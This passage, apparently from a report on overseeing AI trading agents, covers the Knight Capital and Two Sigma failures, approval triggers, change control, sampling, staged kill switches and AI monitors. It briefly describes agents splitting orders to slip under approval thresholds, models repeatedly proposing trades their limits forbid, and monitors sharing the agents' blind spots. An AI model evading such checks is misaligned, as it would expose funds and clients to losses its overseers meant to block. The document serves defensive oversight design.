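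In July 2012 Knight's programmers wrote new code for a New York Stock Exchange service and reused the on-off flag that had once started Power Peg. A technician copied the new code to only seven of the eight servers. Knight did not require a second person to check the work, and nobody did. When the market opened on 1 August, orders carrying the flag reached the eighth server and started Power Peg. Without its counter, Power Peg kept sending orders for customers who already had their shares.

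Staff suspected the new code and made the problem worse by removing it from the seven servers where it was working properly. Orders then started Power Peg on those servers too. By the time staff stopped the system, Knight had bought about $3.5 billion of shares in 80 companies and sold short about $3.15 billion in 74 others.

The loss averaged about $10 million a minute, so a careful reviewer who took five minutes to understand the problem would have cost the firm about $50 million. The account that collected the unwanted shares had a $2 million position limit, but Knight hadn't connected that limit to anything that could block orders. At the average pace at which the account accumulated shares that morning, an automatic $2 million limit would have stopped the trading in about a second.

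### Limits around a language model

*Representation Signatures and Risk-Feedback Alignment in LLM Trading Agents* (Xue, 2026) tested how language models behave when a separate risk program checks their trades. In one experiment, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each managed a simulated portfolio of 51 large American stocks, using real hourly prices. At each of 40 hourly steps, the model had to propose an allocation for every stock, or 2,040 per model in total. The risk program could reduce or block a proposal before it reached the simulated market.

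The models repeatedly proposed too much exposure to shares that move together, and the risk program reduced it. Their rationale for each share described the company but did not account for how closely the shares were linked. Combining linked shares does little to reduce risk. If two shares each have volatility of 30%, a portfolio split equally between them has volatility of 21% when their returns are uncorrelated but 29% when the correlation is 0.9.

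The experiment covers about a week of trading, and Xue presents it as a test of reasoning rather than of profit. It is fair evidence that a capable model can repeatedly attempt trades that its limits forbid, and that the limits still block them. However, an agent with a 5% cap on each share could still put half the portfolio into ten banks, so the fund also needs a cap on groups of linked shares, which a person or a separate program should define.

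### Triggers that are hard to avoid

An approval trigger needs to specify the condition that sets it off, the named person who must answer, the evidence that person will see, and what happens if they don't reply. For most purchases, the trade should not go ahead without a reply. But doing nothing may be more dangerous than acting when a loan is about to fall due or when the trade is a hedge, which protects the fund against a loss.

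The condition should apply to total spending over time. If an agent must ask before spending £1 million, it can place two orders of £600,000 instead. It might do this without intending to evade the rule, because smaller orders get through more often. A limit of £1 million per company per week prevents this.

Bank of England staff have suggested similar controls for payments. Bank Underground's *Could financial infrastructure be used to govern AI agents?* (2025) lists caps on the value and volume of an agent's spending, extra scrutiny of unusual transactions, and the power to cut off an agent in a high-risk situation. The blog post describes this as giving agents revocable access to tools. A fund could similarly let a new agent trade £10,000 a day at first and raise the limit as evidence builds up.

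The letter-writer in The Business Times asked a senior banker whether an agent's permissions could change as conditions do, and the banker said it was a difficult question. One workable answer is to let software tighten limits but require a person to loosen them. If volatility doubles, a program could halve the daily trading limit immediately, and a manager would have to restore it. A false alarm would make the fund miss some trades, but a faulty program couldn't raise its own limits.

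### The altered models at Two Sigma

These limits probably wouldn't have caught the problem at Two Sigma, where many employees could freely edit a database containing some of the settings for the firm's trading models. According to the SEC's January 2025 order, employees had recognised this weakness by March 2019, but the firm didn't fix it until August 2023.

In the meantime, a researcher changed settings in more than a dozen live models without authorisation. The settings controlled how far a model's forecasts had to differ from those of models already in use. The changes weakened this requirement, so the firm was partly betting twice on the same idea and made investments it otherwise wouldn't have made. Some funds did better as a result and others did worse. The changes took place from late 2021 to August 2023, a shorter period than the nearly four years given in the CFA Institute post.

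Two Sigma repaid $165 million to the funds and accounts that had lost money, in addition to the $90 million in penalties. The order also criticised agreements that required departing employees to state that they had not complained to a government agency. Such agreements are relevant to oversight because people inside both Two Sigma and AXA Rosenberg knew of a problem long before clients did.

A reviewer who looked at the individual trades would have seen ordinary orders from an approved model. The firm needed to control changes to the model, which takes five steps:

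1. The person who wants a change records what it is and why.
2. Somebody else runs the old and new versions on the same cases and compares their recommendations.
3. A manager whose pay doesn't depend on the model approves the change.
4. The firm releases it to a small part of the business first, such as 10 of the 200 blocks of flats, with a tested way to go back.
5. A program compares the live version with the approved one every day and reports any difference.

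The fifth step would probably have exposed the altered settings within a day, and would also have found the missing code on Knight's eighth server. Rolling back to an earlier version also needs practice, because Knight's attempt multiplied its losses.

For an AI agent, changes include new instructions, a new tool, a new version of the supplier's model or a higher limit. Raising a limit can alter what the system does more than rewriting the code would, even though staff may regard it as a routine setting.

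### A second model and a log

The fund can check its main valuation model against a second one, and have a person review a building's valuation when the two disagree by more than a set threshold. The right threshold depends on the models' errors. If each model has a typical error of 5% and the errors are unrelated, gaps above 10% would occur by chance in about 47 of the 300 buildings. With a threshold of 15%, the number drops to about ten buildings, which a surveyor could easily visit.

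The second model should use different data from the first, such as surveyors' reports or tenants' sales figures, because models trained on the same property sales can share errors. It can be somewhat less accurate, since the fund uses it to find mistakes and doesn't need to follow its valuations.

For each recommendation a person reviews, an override log should record the reviewer's view before seeing it, the final decision, the reason for any change, and the eventual result. This includes results for rejected recommendations, such as the price of a share a year after a manager refused to buy it. Over time, the fund can use the log to see which kinds of decisions human review improves and adjust its triggers for requiring approval.

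### How many decisions to sample

For decisions that run automatically, staff can check a random sample afterwards. Suppose 1% of the program's rents are wrong. The chance that a sample of *n* contains no errors is 0.99ⁿ. To be 95% confident that the true rate is below 1%, the fund needs a sample so large that a clean result would occur less than 5% of the time at that rate:

0.99ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so *n* ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.99 ≈ 298.1

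The fund therefore has to check 299 decisions and find no errors. A useful shortcut is to divide 3 by the error rate.

| Claim, with 95% confidence | Errors found | Decisions to check |
|---|---|---|
| Error rate below 1% | 0 | 299 |
| Error rate below 1% | 1 | 473 |
| Error rate below 1% | 2 | 628 |
| Error rate below 0.1% | 0 | 2,995 |

The person checking must be able to recognise mistakes. If she notices only 40% of them, a true error rate of 1% looks like 0.4%, and the fund needs 748 checks with no errors found to be 95% confident that the true rate is below 1%. The fund can estimate what share she notices by planting known errors in the sample.

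At 25 rents a month, the fund will have checked 300 in a year. If the supplier replaces the model after six months, the count has to start again, so a large update is a reason to sample more for a while. The result is also an average over all flats. If 5% of flats are unusual, the sample will include only about 15 of them, and the program could get the rent wrong for a fifth of all unusual flats without any of those errors appearing in the sample. The fund should therefore sample unusual flats separately.

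Sampling is a poor way to guard against rare disasters. To show that fewer than one repair request in 10,000 leads to a missed gas leak, the fund would need to check about 30,000 requests and find no missed leaks. A fixed rule that sends every request mentioning gas to a person is cheaper and much safer.

### When stopping creates a new risk

A kill switch can leave a fund worse off if it stops a system partway through a set of trades. Suppose a program is set to buy £10 million of shares that it rates as undervalued, then sell £10 million of index futures to protect the fund against a general fall in the market. A duplicate order triggers the kill switch after the program has bought the shares but before it has sold the futures. If the shares fall 3% with the market before anyone notices, the fund loses £300,000, whereas the duplicate order might have cost £5,000.

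Some hedges also need constant adjustment. A program that protects a portfolio with options may have to trade every day to keep the protection at the same level, so halting its trades lets the risk grow.

A staged shutdown reduces this problem:

1. The system stops opening new positions but completes any hedge that is half finished.
2. It may make only trades that reduce risk, as measured by the broker's records and not its own.
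3. It cancels its remaining orders and passes control to a named person, who has a current list of positions and hedges.
4. The firm cuts off its access.

The right starting point depends on the fault. If the model's forecasts have become unreliable but its orders still work as intended, the firm can usually start at the first stage. A program that sends orders nobody asked for can't be relied on to unwind its own positions, so Knight needed the fourth stage immediately. Someone would still have had to deal with the shares already bought and sold, because the two sets of positions, though similar in total value, were in different companies and didn't reliably offset each other.

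Switching off the fund's property software has very different effects depending on which program stops. Without the rent program, yesterday's rents stay in place and little happens for a week. A report of a gas leak may go unread if the repairs program stops, so tenants need a telephone number that a person answers. The fund should test both shutdowns on a quiet day.

*Bailey calls for AI kill switch ahead of regulation* (Popowicz, 2026) reported in September that Andrew Bailey, the Bank of England's governor, had called for an AI kill switch. Breeden had already raised the idea of a market-wide one. Stopping every firm's agents at once could leave many hedges half finished and would remove buyers as well as sellers. Letting firms complete trades that reduce their risk would be safer, but it would make the halt slower and easier to abuse.

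### Who should watch the systems

When a person approves every decision, someone has considered each case before it affects a tenant and may notice something that no limit anticipated. This is clearly practical for the fund's few dozen sales and loans a year, but not for trading agents. Breeden said in June that firms probably can't have a person approve everything an agent does (Seers, 2026). Cost is also a problem. The letter in The Business Times cites a McKinsey finding that human oversight made up 70–75% of the running costs of a bank's customer-service agent.

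A firm can keep full human approval and still work quickly if people approve rules instead of individual actions. The Asian Banker describes a large bank whose fraud system monitors more than 80 million signals a day. An agent proposes new rules for detecting fraud, and staff approve every rule before the bank uses it. Fraud losses fell by over 20% in the first half of the 2026 financial year compared with a year earlier, though the agent may not have caused the whole drop. The fund does much the same when its committee approves a formula for rebalancing.

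Supervision by limits and monitoring works as fast as the system and doesn't depend on anyone's attention. It can miss harm that stays within the limits, as happened at Two Sigma. Sampling and change control can catch or prevent some of this harm. Some mistakes will still get through, and the total limits determine how much they can cost.

Some firms and supervisors want AI systems to monitor other AI systems. The Asian Banker reports that the Financial Stability Board, in a draft, expected this to become necessary as the number of AI agents grows, because an agent may take hundreds of steps towards a goal and go wrong at any of them. It also reports that some securities regulators are experimenting with a similar practice they call "AI as a judge".

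An automated monitor could greatly reduce the time staff spend on review. Suppose agents make 10,000 decisions a day and 1% are wrong. If the monitor catches 80 of the 100 errors and wrongly flags 2% of the correct decisions, or 198, staff have 278 alerts to check. At five minutes each, that takes about 23 hours, compared with 833 hours for checking every decision. But 20 errors a day still get through. If the monitor is built on the same language model as the agents, these are likely to be errors the model can't recognise. For example, a false headline could cause both the agents and the monitor to make the same mistake.

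Inaccurate monitors can also do harm. Xue gave trading models false or meaningless risk reports and found that these could make the models excessively cautious. Accurate reports improved some models' returns and made others better calibrated, but sometimes a model earned more over a short period without a report. A firm can reasonably let AI monitors flag cases and tighten limits, but it shouldn't let them approve a trade that a hard limit has blocked, because the limit is there for cases where the models are wrong.

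### Agents as a problem of delegation

In a speech published on 11 November 2026, Jonathan Hall of the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee treated these questions as a principal-agent problem, which arises when one person acts for another and may not do what the other wants. Investors have always faced this problem with fund managers, and managers with their traders. According to Legal 500, Hall used three case studies to argue that AI agents may bring a "new age of delegation", but that neither delegation nor the risk of misalignment is new. He stressed governance, transparency and accountability, and said agents must comply with existing rules, but he didn't ask for new regulations.

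This framework fits much of the evidence. Firms already give a new trader a small limit, have somebody else confirm her trades, and keep her from changing her own risk figures. All three controls can be applied to software. The Two Sigma case also shows that the agent who departs from the firm's wishes may be the person in charge of the model.

Incentives designed for human managers work poorly on AI agents, which have no bonus or career to lose. Brunnermeier (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Brave New World in Finance*, argues that delegating to AI also differs from the usual principal-agent problem, in which one side knows something the other doesn't but both describe the world in the same terms. He argues that people may be unable to understand an AI agent's reasons even in principle, in which case they couldn't detect that its aims differ from theirs.

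Brunnermeier's paper is a working outline, and his claim is stronger than the evidence so far supports. People can test what a system does without understanding how it represents the world, as they did in the hint experiments and the 51-stock experiment. But if he is even partly right, a firm should rely less on an agent's explanations and more on controls that work regardless of its reasons, such as a limit of £6 million a day, which works equally well against a bad forecast, a misunderstood goal and a typing error.

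He also recommends dividing markets so that some keep a human fallback. A single fund can do this on a smaller scale by keeping staff who can let a flat, value a building and place a trade without the software. Occasional exercises without AI would show how many of the 300 buildings these staff could manage if the system had to stay off for a month, and could also preserve their skills.
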